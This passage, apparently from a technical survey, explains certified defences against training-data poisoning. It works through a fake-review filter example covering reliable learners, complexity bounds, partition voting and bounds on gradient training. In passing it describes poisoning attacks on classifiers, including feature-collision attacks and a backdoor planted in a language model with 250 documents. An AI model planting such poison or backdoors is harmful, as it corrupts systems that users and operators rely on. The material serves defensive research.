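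The last version suits the shopping site, since nobody alters an honest review to make it look fake. In the small filter, thresholds from 4 to 8 fit the clean data. An account with 12 reviews is labeled "fake" for any radius. An account with one review is labeled "genuine" with a radius of 4, because those thresholds first disagree at 5 reviews. That label is safe if the owner cut the count by at most three, but not if the account would otherwise have posted 12 reviews.

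An attacker can also shrink the radius by moving the input towards the boundary. The paper therefore defines a *safely reliable region*, the inputs that keep a radius of at least r₂ after an attacker moves them by up to r₁. For linear classifiers on log-concave data with unit spread in every direction, if the answer must match the original label, this region contains at least 1 − 2(r₁ + r₂) of inputs, minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. When r₁ and r₂ are both 0.05, this lower bound is 80 percent before subtracting that term, or 90 percent if only people with an unfavourable label alter their inputs.

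To compute a radius for linear classifiers, the learner searches for the nearest point on which two classifiers that fit the data disagree. This is a constrained optimisation problem that general-purpose solvers can attempt, but a solver that misses the nearest point will give a radius that is too large. The paper leaves open how to do this efficiently for neural networks.

An attacker may both poison the training data and alter the input. Balcan and colleagues note that their levels remain valid for the altered input because the guarantee covers every input. To match the original input's label, the learner can use the lowest level among all inputs within the attacker's reach, provided they share a label. In the threshold example, suppose the attacker can move an input by up to 2. The level at 60.5 is 0.06, but the input may have started at 58.5, where the level is 0.04, so the learner should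 use 0.04 to cover both attacks. How often such an attacker can force abstention is an open question.

### When test inputs come from somewhere else

A level does not depend on how the test inputs arise, so a change in the mix of reviews cannot make a guaranteed label wrong. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* notes that this holds even if the training and test inputs do not overlap at all, a case where many earlier bounds on average error are uninformative. The change does affect coverage. On clean data, with the sample size that gives a sampling error of ε, the learner answers on average at least a fraction 1 − Θε − δ of the new inputs. Θ is the disagreement coefficient that measures distance on the old inputs and disagreement on the new ones, and δ is a small allowance for an unlucky training set.

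This transfer depends entirely on the class. Suppose the training examples are all clean, with inputs from 1 to 100, and the learner is given an input of 150. Label 0 would contradict 50 examples, so the learner outputs label 1 with a level of 0.49. If the biggest accounts turn out to belong to professional product testers, that label is wrong, and the learner could not have detected the error from any training example.

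Other work gives up certainty about single predictions in return for guarantees that are easier to compute. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes PQ learning, in which the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. It may abstain, but it must have low error on the test inputs it answers and must seldom abstain on inputs like those in training. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner instead accepts or rejects the whole batch of test inputs. One method accepts the batch only if few of its inputs fall in a region where good classifiers may disagree. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects the two by showing how to build a learner that rejects single inputs by repeatedly running one that judges whole batches, including when the data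 are noisy. None of these replaces a correctness certificate, because a learner with low average error can still get the targeted input wrong.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies another model, in which the learner sees a stream of inputs one at a time and learns each true label afterwards. An adversary may insert any inputs into the stream but cannot falsify labels. For thresholds, a learner that always answers can be wrong on a constant fraction of the stream, because the adversary keeps choosing inputs close to the boundary. A learner that answers only in the agreement region never errs, and after n honest inputs it abstains on the next one with probability at most 1/n. For general classes, *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives a learner that knows the distribution of honest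 inputs. Over T rounds it makes on the order of d·log T mistakes and abstains on at most two honest inputs in expectation. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) notes that one error on a targeted input matters little in this setting. For the shopping site, however, that one error may be the kettle review, and false labels would violate the model's assumptions.

### Checks before relying on a level

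An operator can catch some of these failures with a few checks.

1. *Compare the best fit with the budget.* Run ERM once on the training set. If the lowest error exceeds η + ν, discard the levels for that budget. If it comes close, find out which sources supply the examples that the best classifier contradicts.
2. *Try to refute the guarantee.* Keep some staff-labelled reviews out of training and look at those that the learner answers at the required level. One wrong answer shows that an assumption has failed, unless the employee made a mistake or the operator has already allowed for exceptions through ν. If 3,000 such answers contain no error, fewer than about 0.1 percent of answers on similar reviews are wrong, with 95 percent confidence. A random sample can expose a badly wrong class, but it will probably miss an attack on a single review.
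3. *Set trusted labels against the rest.* Data that fit perfectly may stop fitting when honest labels cover the same inputs. Fresh staff labels for 51, 52 and 53 would contradict the threshold of 54 three times. The site should spend some of its staff labels on reviews near the boundary and on those where an error would be expensive.
4. *Subtract before comparing.* A level of 0.06 computed with ν = 0 covers any combination of corruption and honest error that adds up to at most 0.06. If the site expects 2 percent honest error and 1.9 percent corruption, it should require a level of at least 0.039 and ask for more wherever it is unsure of either figure.
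5. *Look at where the new inputs lie.* Run the learner on recent unlabelled reviews and track the share it answers. A fall suggests that the inputs have moved towards the boundary. A high level far outside the range of the training data rests on the class alone, so a person should check a sample of those reviews however high their levels are.

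## Flexible models: assuming a simple truth instead of a small class

Threshold rules cannot describe a site where the busiest accounts belong to honest product testers. To allow for such exceptions, an operator could choose a much larger hypothesis class, such as every possible labelling of the number line. With that class, Balcan and colleagues' learner abstains on every input outside the training set, even without an attacker, because the class contains classifiers that fit the data equally well but disagree about that input's label.

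Many of these classifiers are implausible. In the threshold example with training inputs from 1 to 100, a classifier that fits the data but gives 80.5 the label 0 must switch from 1 to 0 just after 80 and back to 1 before 81. Blum and Saless let the user discount such classifiers with a *complexity measure*, which gives less natural classifiers higher numbers. The class can then be as large as the user likes, because the guarantee relies on the target function being simple.

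### A label with a range of complexities

The user supplies a corruption budget b, here the largest number of examples that the attacker may have added. For each input x, the learner returns a label y and two complexity values, c_low and c_high. Blum and Saless call a learner *regularized robustly reliable* if its output always meets two conditions:

- Some classifier with complexity c_low gives x the label y and makes at most b mistakes on the training set S′ that the learner received.
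- Every classifier that gives x a different label and makes at most b mistakes on S′ has a complexity of at least c_high.

The label y is then correct if the attacker added at most b examples and the target function's complexity is below c_high. The target labels every clean example correctly, so it makes at most b mistakes on S′. If it gave x a label other than y, its complexity would be at least c_high.

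For measures that depend only on the classifier, the generic algorithm has two steps:

1. Find the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes on S′. Its complexity is c_low, and the label it gives x is y.
2. Find the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes on S′ and gives x a different label. Its complexity is c_high.

The learner abstains if the two values are equal. The lower value, c_low, can also be used to check the assumptions. No classifier simpler than c_low fits the data within the budget, so an operator who believes the target is simpler is wrong about either the target or the budget.

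Balcan and colleagues' learner outputs a budget for a fixed class, whereas this one takes the budget b as an input, although it can also return a table of answers for many budgets. Once a user chooses a complexity bound c, the classifiers with complexity at most c form an ordinary hypothesis class, and the learner guarantees a label exactly where all members of that class with at most b mistakes agree.

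Blum and Saless prove that no learner of this kind can guarantee more inputs, whatever the value of c. As with the original learner, if two classifiers within the complexity bound and the budget disagree on x, either could be the target.

### An attacker who can only add examples

For this learner, the robustly reliable region contains the inputs whose range includes the target's complexity no matter which examples the attacker adds. Blum and Saless show that this region is the agreement region of the classifiers that are no more complex than the target and make at most b mistakes on the clean set. When the attacker can replace examples, Balcan and colleagues' region depends on classifiers that make up to 2b mistakes on the clean set, which is why the distance is 2η.

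The difference arises because an attacker who replaces examples also removes honest evidence. In the threshold example, an attacker who could replace five examples made a threshold of 61 possible by relabelling half of the ten honest examples that contradict it. If the attacker can only add examples, all ten remain and the learner discards that threshold. The attacker can then block only inputs between 45 and 56, instead of between 40 and 61.

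The attacker's best strategy against this region is to add nothing. The learner considers every classifier with at most b mistakes, even if nobody has attacked. Another example can only increase a classifier's number of mistakes, so it can rule out alternatives to the target but never add new ones. The drawback of this protection is that the learner abstains between 45 and 56 even on clean data.

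For measures that do not depend on the training data, the guarantee also holds if the attacker relabels or replaces up to b examples, since the target still makes at most b mistakes on S′. But such an attacker can block more inputs, because classifiers with up to 2b mistakes on the clean data become possible again.

### Counting label changes along a line

If each input is a single number, one natural measure of a rule's complexity is how many times the label changes as the input increases. The label changes once under a threshold rule, and twice under a rule that labels quiet accounts genuine, busy ones fake and the very busiest genuine.

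Blum and Saless give an example with sixteen training examples, seven positive and nine negative. The following row of labels produces the same results, with x marking the test input:

+ − − + + x + + − + − − + − − − −

| Budget b | Fewest changes if x is + | Fewest changes if x is − | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | +, [7, 9) |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | +, [5, 7) |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | +, [3, 5) |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | +, [2, 4) |
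| 4 | 1 | 3 | +, [1, 3) |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +, [1, 2) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Abstains |
| 7 or 8 | 1 | 0 | −, [0, 1) |
| 9 to 16 | 0 | 0 | Abstains |

The range [7, 9) includes 7 but not 9. With no mistakes allowed, a classifier needs seven changes to fit the row, or nine if it also labels x negative, because that splits a run of four positives. With a budget of 1, it can ignore one isolated example and needs two fewer changes. At a budget of 6, one change is enough for either label, so the data support neither label over the other. Blum and Saless's poster on the work gives the output for this row as "I don't know!" At 7, a classifier can ignore all the positive examples and label the whole line negative. For budgets of 9 and above, the published table gives the complexity as 1, but this must be a misprint, because a classifier can then also ignore all nine negative examples and label the whole line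 positive without any changes.

The output is positive at a budget of four and negative at a budget of seven, but these guarantees do not conflict. The first covers targets with at most two changes, if the attacker added at most four examples. The second covers only targets that never change label, and if such a target labels everything negative, the attacker must have added at least seven examples.

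A user can also start from a bound on the target's complexity and look up the attack budget that the guarantee tolerates. If the target has at most two changes, x is positive even if the attacker added four examples. If it may have four changes, the guarantee covers only two added examples. If it may have eight, the guarantee holds only if the attacker added none, and if it may have nine or more, the learner must abstain.

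The learner computes these values without retraining, using two sets of tables. It goes through the training examples from left to right. For each example and each number of mistakes j up to b, it stores the fewest changes so far if the last example the classifier accepted is positive, and the fewest if that example is negative. If the next example is positive, accepting it adds one change if the last accepted example was negative, and none if it was positive. Ignoring it uses up one mistake. The learner then does the same from right to left.

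When a test input arrives, the learner looks up the tables on either side of it and tries every way of dividing the b mistakes between the two sides. In the row above with b = 1, the five examples to the left of x need two changes with no mistakes and one change with one mistake. The eleven to the right need five changes with no mistakes and three with one. Allowing the mistake on the right gives 2 + 3 = 5 changes, and allowing it on the left gives 1 + 5 = 6, so the fewest for a positive x is 5. A negative x adds a change on each side of it, for a total of 7. There are only b + 1 ways to divide the mistakes, so each answer takes time of order b, regardless of the size of the training set.

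The ranges in the table are never more than two wide. For an input outside the training set, a classifier can always switch label just before the input and switch back just after it, so c_high is at most c_low + 2. Setting the complexity bound too cautiously can therefore make the learner abstain much more often. Suppose the true rule has one change and the data need one change to fit within the budget. If the operator allows for three changes, the learner abstains on every new input. Allowing for two causes far fewer abstentions, because a single extra change flips all the labels from there to the end of the line and so fits the budget only if it is close to an end.

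Blum and Saless also show that when the complexity bound equals the target's actual number of changes, c, a random clean sample of order (b + 1)c/ε is enough for coverage of 1 − ε, up to logarithmic factors. The proof marks off a stretch containing a share ε/(2c) of inputs on each side of every change, and assumes the target leaves room for these stretches. With this much data, every stretch is likely to contain at least b + 1 examples. A classifier with at most b mistakes must then get at least one example right in every stretch, so it must change label close to each of the target's changes. These are all the c changes it is allowed, so it agrees with the target outside the stretches.

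With the constants from the proof, 2c(2(b + 1) + 8 ln(2c/δ))/ε examples are enough with probability 1 − δ. Suppose the shopping site's rule has three changes, the honest labels are a random sample of reviews, and the manufacturer can only add examples. With δ = 1 percent, the labels from staff and verified buyers (b = 215 out of 40,000) give coverage of at least 93 percent. Including the open accounts (b = 1,715 out of 90,000) lowers this to about 76 percent.

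Interval probability mass, another of Blum and Saless' measures, penalises short stretches directly. With n training examples, each stretch of constant label adds n/(1 + k) to the complexity, where k is the number of examples in the stretch. If n is 100, a stretch with 49 examples adds 2, while one with a single example adds 50. A user can then rule out tiny exceptions without knowing the exact number of label changes. The learner for this measure assumes an attacker who relabels up to b examples, and its tables have an extra dimension to record where the current stretch began.

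### Distance to the boundary

Most inputs have more than one feature, so label changes cannot be counted along a line. An operator that can measure the distance between inputs can instead assume that the target does not change label close to the test input. The *local margin* r of a classifier at x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and the complexity is 1/r.

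For this measure, the learner only needs to sort distances. If a classifier gives x the label y, its local margin is at most the distance from x to the (b + 1)st nearest training example with another label, because the budget lets it misclassify b of these examples but not all of the nearest b + 1. A classifier reaches this limit if it gives the label y to everything closer to x than the (b + 1)st example and agrees with the training labels elsewhere.

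Suppose the nearest examples labelled genuine are at distances 1, 4 and 6 from the kettle review, and the nearest labelled fake are at 2, 2.5 and 3. The manufacturer planted the one at distance 1.

| Budget b | Largest margin if the review is fake | Largest margin if it is genuine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Genuine, [0.5, 1) |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | Fake, [0.25, 0.4) |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Fake, [0.17, 0.33) |

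With b = 1, the learner guarantees "fake" if the target's complexity is below 0.4, meaning its local margin at the review is above 2.5. All inputs within 2.5 of the review then have the same true label as the review. If the review were genuine, the two examples labelled fake at distances 2 and 2.5 would both have false labels, which would exceed the attacker's budget of one. A larger budget requires a stronger assumption, and with b = 2 the margin must be above 3.

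The method works with any number of labels if c_high comes from the second-simplest label. It resembles a nearest-neighbour vote, for which Gao and colleagues could certify only stability. This method can certify correctness because of the assumption about the margin.

### A margin around all the data

The *global margin* of a classifier is its smallest margin across the clean training examples and the test input x. The complexity is again one divided by this margin. Here the user assumes that a gap separates the labels throughout the data, not only near x.

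Suppose each review has a single score. The training set has examples labeled fake at 1, 2 and 3 and examples labeled genuine at 4, 8, 9 and 10. The manufacturer planted the example at 4. The review to classify scores 5, and b is 1. If the review is fake, the best classifier ignores the example at 4. The nearest opposite labels are then at 5 and 8, and a boundary halfway between them leaves a margin of 1.5. If the review is genuine, ignoring any one example still leaves opposite labels no more than 2 apart, so the margin is at most 1. The learner outputs "fake" with the range [0.67, 1). The label is correct if the true boundary is more than 1 away from the review and from every honest example.

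With many features, the learner cannot find the best examples to ignore by inspection. To test whether a margin r is possible, it links every two examples that have different labels and lie less than 2r apart. No classifier can label both correctly with a margin of r around each, so the learner must ignore at least one example from every link. Once no links remain, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the remaining examples has a margin of at least r. The problem is therefore to find the smallest set that includes at least one example from every link, called a minimum vertex cover.

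This problem is hard on general graphs, but with two labels every link joins a fake example to a genuine one, which makes the graph bipartite. By Kőnig's theorem, the minimum vertex cover of a bipartite graph is the same size as its maximum matching, the largest set of links that share no examples. Fast algorithms can find a maximum matching.

The learner tries each label for the test input. It must ignore every example with the opposite label less than 2r away from the input, and it uses a matching to count how many more it must ignore. In the example, testing "genuine" with r = 1.5 means ignoring the fake example at 3. The examples at 2 and 4 are still linked, so the learner must also ignore one of them, which brings the total to two and exceeds the budget. A binary search finds the largest margin that each label allows. The learner computes the matchings for the training data in advance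 and only updates them for each input, which can be much faster than recomputing them.

With three or more labels, computing the best possible values is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Blum and Saless prove this using graphs in which every vertex has three links, where finding a minimum vertex cover is hard. Apart from one trivial case, such a graph can easily be coloured with three colours so that linked vertices have different colours. The proof turns each vertex into a training example and its colour into the label. Each example has one feature per link, which is 1 if the link touches the vertex and 0 otherwise. Linked vertices then differ in four features and unlinked ones in six, so a suitable margin recreates exactly the original links. A learner that computed the best values quickly would therefore also find a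 minimum vertex cover quickly.

An operator with three labels could still compute a safe range, though one narrower than the best. Every link in a matching requires the classifier to ignore a different example, so the size of a matching is a lower bound on the number of ignored examples for any number of labels. If this bound exceeds b, the learner can rule out a label at that margin without solving the hard problem.

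### Who can justify a complexity bound

The user has to decide which complexities are "unnatural", in Blum and Saless' word, because the training data cannot determine this. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the data imply that the target's complexity is at least c_low, but they give no upper limit, since the target may have exceptions that no example covers.

Someone who knows how the labels are assigned may be able to supply a limit. If the shopping site's own policy defined suspicious accounts by how many reviews they post a day, with one exemption for registered testers, the operator could find the number of changes in the policy. A bound on margins is plausible where small differences rarely change the label, as with handwritten digits.

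Such a bound is hard to defend for fake reviews. The manufacturer writes the kettle review itself and can copy an honest review, changing a few words. The fake then lies very close to a genuine review, so the target's margin there is tiny. The assumption therefore fails on the input the manufacturer cares about, even without any poisoning. It is more reasonable to assume a margin for inputs that nobody has a motive to design.

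An operator can use trusted labels to refute a margin assumption but not to confirm it. If employees label one review fake and another genuine, and the two are 1.5 apart, the target function cannot have a margin above 0.75 around both. The operator should also choose the measure and the distance before training on untrusted data. In a feature collision attack, planted images sit close to the target image in a network's internal representation. If the network learned that representation from poisoned data, the attacker may have influenced the distances the guarantee relies on.

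### What each answer costs

The generic algorithm can find c_low once, during training, but it must solve a new optimisation problem for every test input to find c_high. If the measure depends on the test input, it may also have to search for c_low again. Blum and Saless concede that "in general these guarantees can be very expensive computationally".

The special cases also differ in how much computation they need. Local margin needs one distance per training example for each answer. Global margin starts with the distance between every two training examples that have different labels. If 8 percent of the site's 90,000 reviews are fake, that is about 600 million distances to compute and sort before the first answer.

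For other complexity measures, such as the degree of a polynomial whose sign gives the label, the learner needs a procedure that always finds the simplest classifier with at most b mistakes. Blum and Saless call this *empirical complexity minimisation*, by analogy with ERM. The learner runs the procedure once to find y and c_low. It then forces the other label by adding copies of the test input with that label, as the ERM-based learner does, and runs the procedure again to find c_high. Here b + 1 copies are enough. But no efficient way to run the procedure exactly is known in general, even for polynomials of degree one, which are linear classifiers.

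*Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners* (Blum and Saless, 2026), the version in the proceedings of a learning theory conference, still limits its claim of answering faster than retraining to "certain interesting cases". *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, a short summary of the work, suggests more broadly that a learner can sometimes replace full retraining with a quicker check for each input. The fast algorithms so far depend on inputs along a line or on a distance measure that the operator already trusts, and a filter that reads reviews with a neural network has neither.

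## Guarantees for neural networks: voting and bounds on training

Nobody can run ERM exactly on a neural network, so a review filter that uses one cannot provide the robustness levels that Balcan and colleagues' learner does. Its operator can still get stability certificates. Most methods train many networks on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. A newer approach trains a single network and computes a range that contains every network an attacker could have caused the training to produce.

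### A vote among models that share no data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts as follows.

1. Turn each example into a number with a fixed rule, called a hash function, and use the remainder after dividing by k to choose the example's part. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
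3. Give each test input the label that most models choose. If two labels tie, take the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move an honest example to another part by adding or removing other examples. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote.

Suppose the shopping site sorts reviews into "genuine", "paid for" and "off topic". It trains 50 models, and 30 of them vote "genuine", 15 "paid for" and 5 "off topic". One planted review can turn a "genuine" vote into a "paid for" vote, which cuts the lead of 15 by two. Seven planted reviews can narrow the count to 23 to 22 without changing the label, but an eighth could reverse it. A label that leads the runner-up by L votes survives L/2 changed votes, or (L − 1)/2 if the runner-up would win a tie, rounded down in both cases.

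Replacing an example can change two votes, because it removes the example from one part and may add the new one to another. A prediction guaranteed against seven changes is therefore guaranteed against only three replacements. Relabelling an example affects only one model if the hash ignores the label, as the sum of pixel values does, because the example stays in its part.

The site can use the same idea to reduce its budget. If it hashes the account instead of the review, all of an account's labels go to the same model, so the account can change only one vote however many labels it supplies. Without the purchased collection, the site had to allow for 1,715 corrupted examples. With hashing by account, it has to allow for at most 415 changed votes, because the manufacturer controls at most 300 open accounts, 100 verified buyers and 15 reviews in the staff sample.

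The argument fails if the models share anything that the site computed from the whole training set. Levine and Feizi started from published code that scaled images by constants taken from the full data, even when it trained on a small subset, and they had to correct this. A vocabulary list or a training setting chosen using all the reviews would cause the same problem. Training must also be repeatable, or a model could change its vote without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed.

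### More models, less data for each

Even a unanimous vote of k models survives at most k/2 changes. To withstand a larger attack, the operator needs more models, and each one then learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The fifth column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified label. The last column is their training time per model multiplied by the number of models.

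| Data | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy on clean data | Changes half the images withstand | Training time, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
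| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that a network trained on 20 of them is right about half the time, and 3,000 such networks voting together are right 93 percent of the time. Photographs are harder, and as CIFAR-10 is split into more parts, the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the benefit of the extra votes.

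A cleverer attack cannot lower these figures, but the budgets for photographs are small. The targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 described earlier altered 50 or 500 training images. Altering an image usually changes its pixel sum, so each altered image counts as two changes, and even the smaller attack makes 100 changes.

The shopping site has a similar problem. To withstand 1,715 changed votes, it needs more than 3,430 models even if they all agree, and each would learn from about 26 reviews, of which perhaps two are fake. Hashing by account reduces this to just over 830 models with about 108 reviews each. The problem is worse for a language model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a vote that withstands 250 documents needs more than 500 language models, each trained on less than 0.2 percent of the text.

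### When only the labels can be false

An attacker who can change labels but not inputs leaves the operator with a large amount of trustworthy unlabelled data. Levine and Feizi use this data in a second version of their method, where all the models share a representation learned from every input without its label. Each model then learns from the labels in its own part of the training set.

On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models with about 50 labels each reach 89 percent accuracy on clean data, and the predictions for half of the test images withstand 392 false labels. Accuracy was 44.5 percent with 1,000 models that each learned only from their own part of the data. On MNIST, the predictions for half of the images withstand 645 false labels. A specialised version that only distinguishes the digits 1 and 7 classifies 95.5 percent of images correctly, and each of those correct predictions withstands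 5,952 false labels among the 13,007 training labels.

These certificates fail if the attacker can also choose inputs. Planted inputs could distort the shared representation. They would also change the division into parts, because this version sorts the inputs and assigns them to parts in turn, so one new input shifts all those after it. The kettle manufacturer writes reviews, so the site could use this version only if it learned the representation from text the manufacturer cannot influence and assigned reviews to parts by a hash instead of by sorted order.

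Rosenfeld and colleagues published an earlier defence against false labels, called randomised smoothing, in 2020. Levine and Feizi describe it as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability, training a classifier on the result, repeating this many times and taking the consensus. A few false labels make little difference because the training sets already contain many random ones.

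Suppose there are two labels and each flips with probability 40 percent. If the attacker changes one original label, the probability of any particular set of noisy labels grows by a factor of at most 60/40, or 1.5. If models trained on 5 percent of the noisy training sets disagree with the consensus prediction, that share can rise to at most 7.5 percent after one false label and about 38 percent after five, which is still too few to change the consensus.

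Training thousands of noisy classifiers would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the consensus directly. They can apply these to a representation learned from unlabelled inputs. The random flips hurt performance on a task with ten classes. On MNIST, accuracy on clean data was below 60 percent, and most test predictions were not guaranteed against 200 false labels. On CIFAR-10, half were guaranteed against 175. The vote with a shared representation did better on both datasets.

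### Random samples, overlapping parts and a second round

Later methods change how the models share the data or how the operator counts their votes. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) analyses bagging, an old technique that trains each model on a random sample of the training set. If each sample has 100 of 60,000 examples and the attacker corrupts 100, about 85 percent of the samples contain no corrupted example. The attacker therefore cannot change the winning label if it wins by a wide enough margin over all possible samples.

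Training a model on every possible sample is infeasible, so the method estimates the margin from a limited number of samples, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The estimate is also valid only if the attacker cannot know the random draw in advance, whereas the fixed hash does not need to be secret.

Jia and colleagues report a *certified accuracy* of 91.1 percent on MNIST when the attacker can modify, delete or insert 100 examples. This is the share of test images that the method both labels correctly and certifies for that budget. Using 1,200 models trained on disjoint parts of the data gives a higher figure, 92.1 percent, for 100 insertions or deletions. The figure is lower, 86.5 percent, for 100 replacements, because these can count as 200 changes.

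On CIFAR-10, disjoint parts give higher certified accuracy than random sampling. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report 46 percent against less than 40 for ten insertions, and about 34 percent against less than 25 for twenty. The random methods had an allowed error rate of 0.1 percent. That allowance covers a test set of fixed size, so the risk of a false certificate builds up in a filter that keeps classifying new reviews.

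Wang and colleagues propose finite aggregation, which keeps the fixed hash but uses each example in several models. It divides the data into kd small parts and trains kd models, using each part in d of them. Every model still learns from about 1/k of the data, and one corrupted example still reaches 1/k of the models.

The gain comes from looking at how those models vote. Suppose d is 4, and of the four models that use a certain part, three vote for the winning label and one for the runner-up. The attacker can switch the first three to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by six, but gains nothing from the fourth. A calculation that ignored the votes would have to assume a cut of eight. The certificate adds up the cuts from the most damaging parts the attacker could choose, so it is never worse than one based on the lead alone for the same models.

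The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The columns with overlapping parts use d = 32 and d = 16.

| Examples added or removed | 50 models, separate parts | 1,600 models, overlapping parts | 250 models, separate parts | 4,000 models, overlapping parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |

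Overlap adds at most about four percentage points here and does not reduce accuracy on clean data, but it requires training many times more models. At the speed Levine and Feizi reported, training 50 models takes 75 minutes on one GPU, and training 1,600 takes about 40 hours.

An improvement that takes less compute uses the votes that don't count toward either of the top two labels, such as the five "off topic" votes in the example with 50 models. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the top two labels, in which each model votes for the one it scores higher. If four of the five "off topic" models score "genuine" higher, the second round ends 34 to 16. That lead survives eight changed votes, compared with seven for the original lead.

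The second round also gives the attacker more ways to change the prediction. The attacker can turn votes in the run-off, push the leading label out of the top two, or lift a third label into the run-off that then beats the leader. The certificate has to be the smallest number of changes that any of these requires. Rezaei and colleagues found that adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on traffic signs. In some cases, separate parts with a run-off beat finite aggregation with about a thirty-second of the training computation, although accuracy on clean data may fall slightly.

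They also report gains of 12 to 27 points over finite aggregation, but these come mainly from using more computation for each model. When both methods used the same improved models, the run-off added at most 3.7 points. It adds nothing when there are only two labels, as in a filter that separates fake reviews from genuine ones, because both rounds are then the same vote.

### How much poisoning any learner could withstand

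The small budgets on photographs might be a weakness of voting, or they might be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires at least n clean examples, then any learner trained on N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n corrupted ones.

A rough argument supports the limit. Suppose two possible rules are so similar that a learner needs about n clean examples to tell them apart. Then only about one example in n distinguishes them, or about N/n of the N training examples. An attacker who can corrupt half of those can make the evidence for the two rules equal, as in the proofs about the robustly reliable region, so no learner can tell which rule is true.

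Voting gets close to this limit. If n examples are enough to train an accurate model, N examples can be split into N/n parts, each training a model with one vote, and the attacker has to change a fixed share of those votes. The conjecture therefore implies that voting over disjoint or overlapping parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its models use the most data-efficient learner. The 2022 paper verified the conjecture in several special cases but did not prove it in general.

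If it is true, reducing the number of examples a learner needs helps an operator more than improving how votes are counted. Suppose the site's network needs 500 labelled reviews before it is accurate. The site's 90,000 reviews then divide into 180 parts, so a vote withstands at most 90 changes, and no other method could withstand many times more. To withstand the required 415 changes, the site would need a network that learns from roughly 100 reviews. A network already trained on other text might do so, as long as the manufacturer had no influence on that text.

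### Bounding every network that training could produce

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) avoid the computation needed to train many models by training only one. During training, they calculate a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could have caused.

A network learns in steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, computes for every example how each weight should change to fit it better (the gradient), and moves the weights by a small multiple of the average. The calculation of the ranges follows the same steps:

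1. Start every range at the initial value of its weight, with no width.
2. For each example in the batch, find the lowest and highest gradient possible for any weights within the current ranges.
3. Average these over the batch, allowing for the worst choice of n corrupted examples.
4. Move the two ends of each range by the lowest and highest resulting update, and go on to the next batch.

A planted example could have an enormous gradient, so training has to cap each gradient at some value κ. Suppose κ is 1, a batch has 1,000 examples, and the attacker can replace ten. At worst, ten gradients change from 1 to −1, which changes the average by 0.02. If each step moves the weights by a tenth of the average, every step can shift a weight by another 0.002, in addition to the effects of earlier shifts.

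To certify a prediction, the operator runs the test input through the network with a range in place of each weight. If the chosen label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, no attack within the budget could have changed the label.

These ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation treats each weight separately, as though the attacker could corrupt different examples for each one, and allows n new corruptions in every batch. The excess width accumulates with each training step, so useful guarantees often require large batches or short training. Sosnin and colleagues also obtain weaker guarantees for tasks with many labels than for tasks with two labels or a numerical output.

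The certificate assumes that the initial weights, the training settings and the order of the examples are the same with and without the attack. A corrupted example must therefore occupy the same position in the order as the one it replaces. If the manufacturer adds a review and every later review shifts by one place, the basic guarantee no longer applies. Sosnin and colleagues note that they could relax these assumptions, but this would require more computation and loosen the bounds.

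They compared their method directly with voting on MNIST with false labels, with the images reduced to 32 features. They put the time for 3,000 voting models at about 20 hours, while their method took a few seconds. Levine and Feizi's timings suggest about eight hours for the same vote, without the shared representation. Voting gave stronger guarantees at every attack size tested. The bounds on training beat randomised smoothing only when there were few false labels.

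The method did better when it trained less of the network. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues took a small convolutional network that separated normal from abnormal eye scans and retrained only its last layer to recognize a disease absent from the earlier training. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. Certified accuracy stayed above that of the original network until the attacker could mislabel 600 scans per batch, a fifth of those with the new disease. The guarantees weakened faster when the attacker could also alter images. All the guarantees depend on the earlier training being clean, because the method computes its ranges only from the start of retraining.

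### Exact answers for very small models

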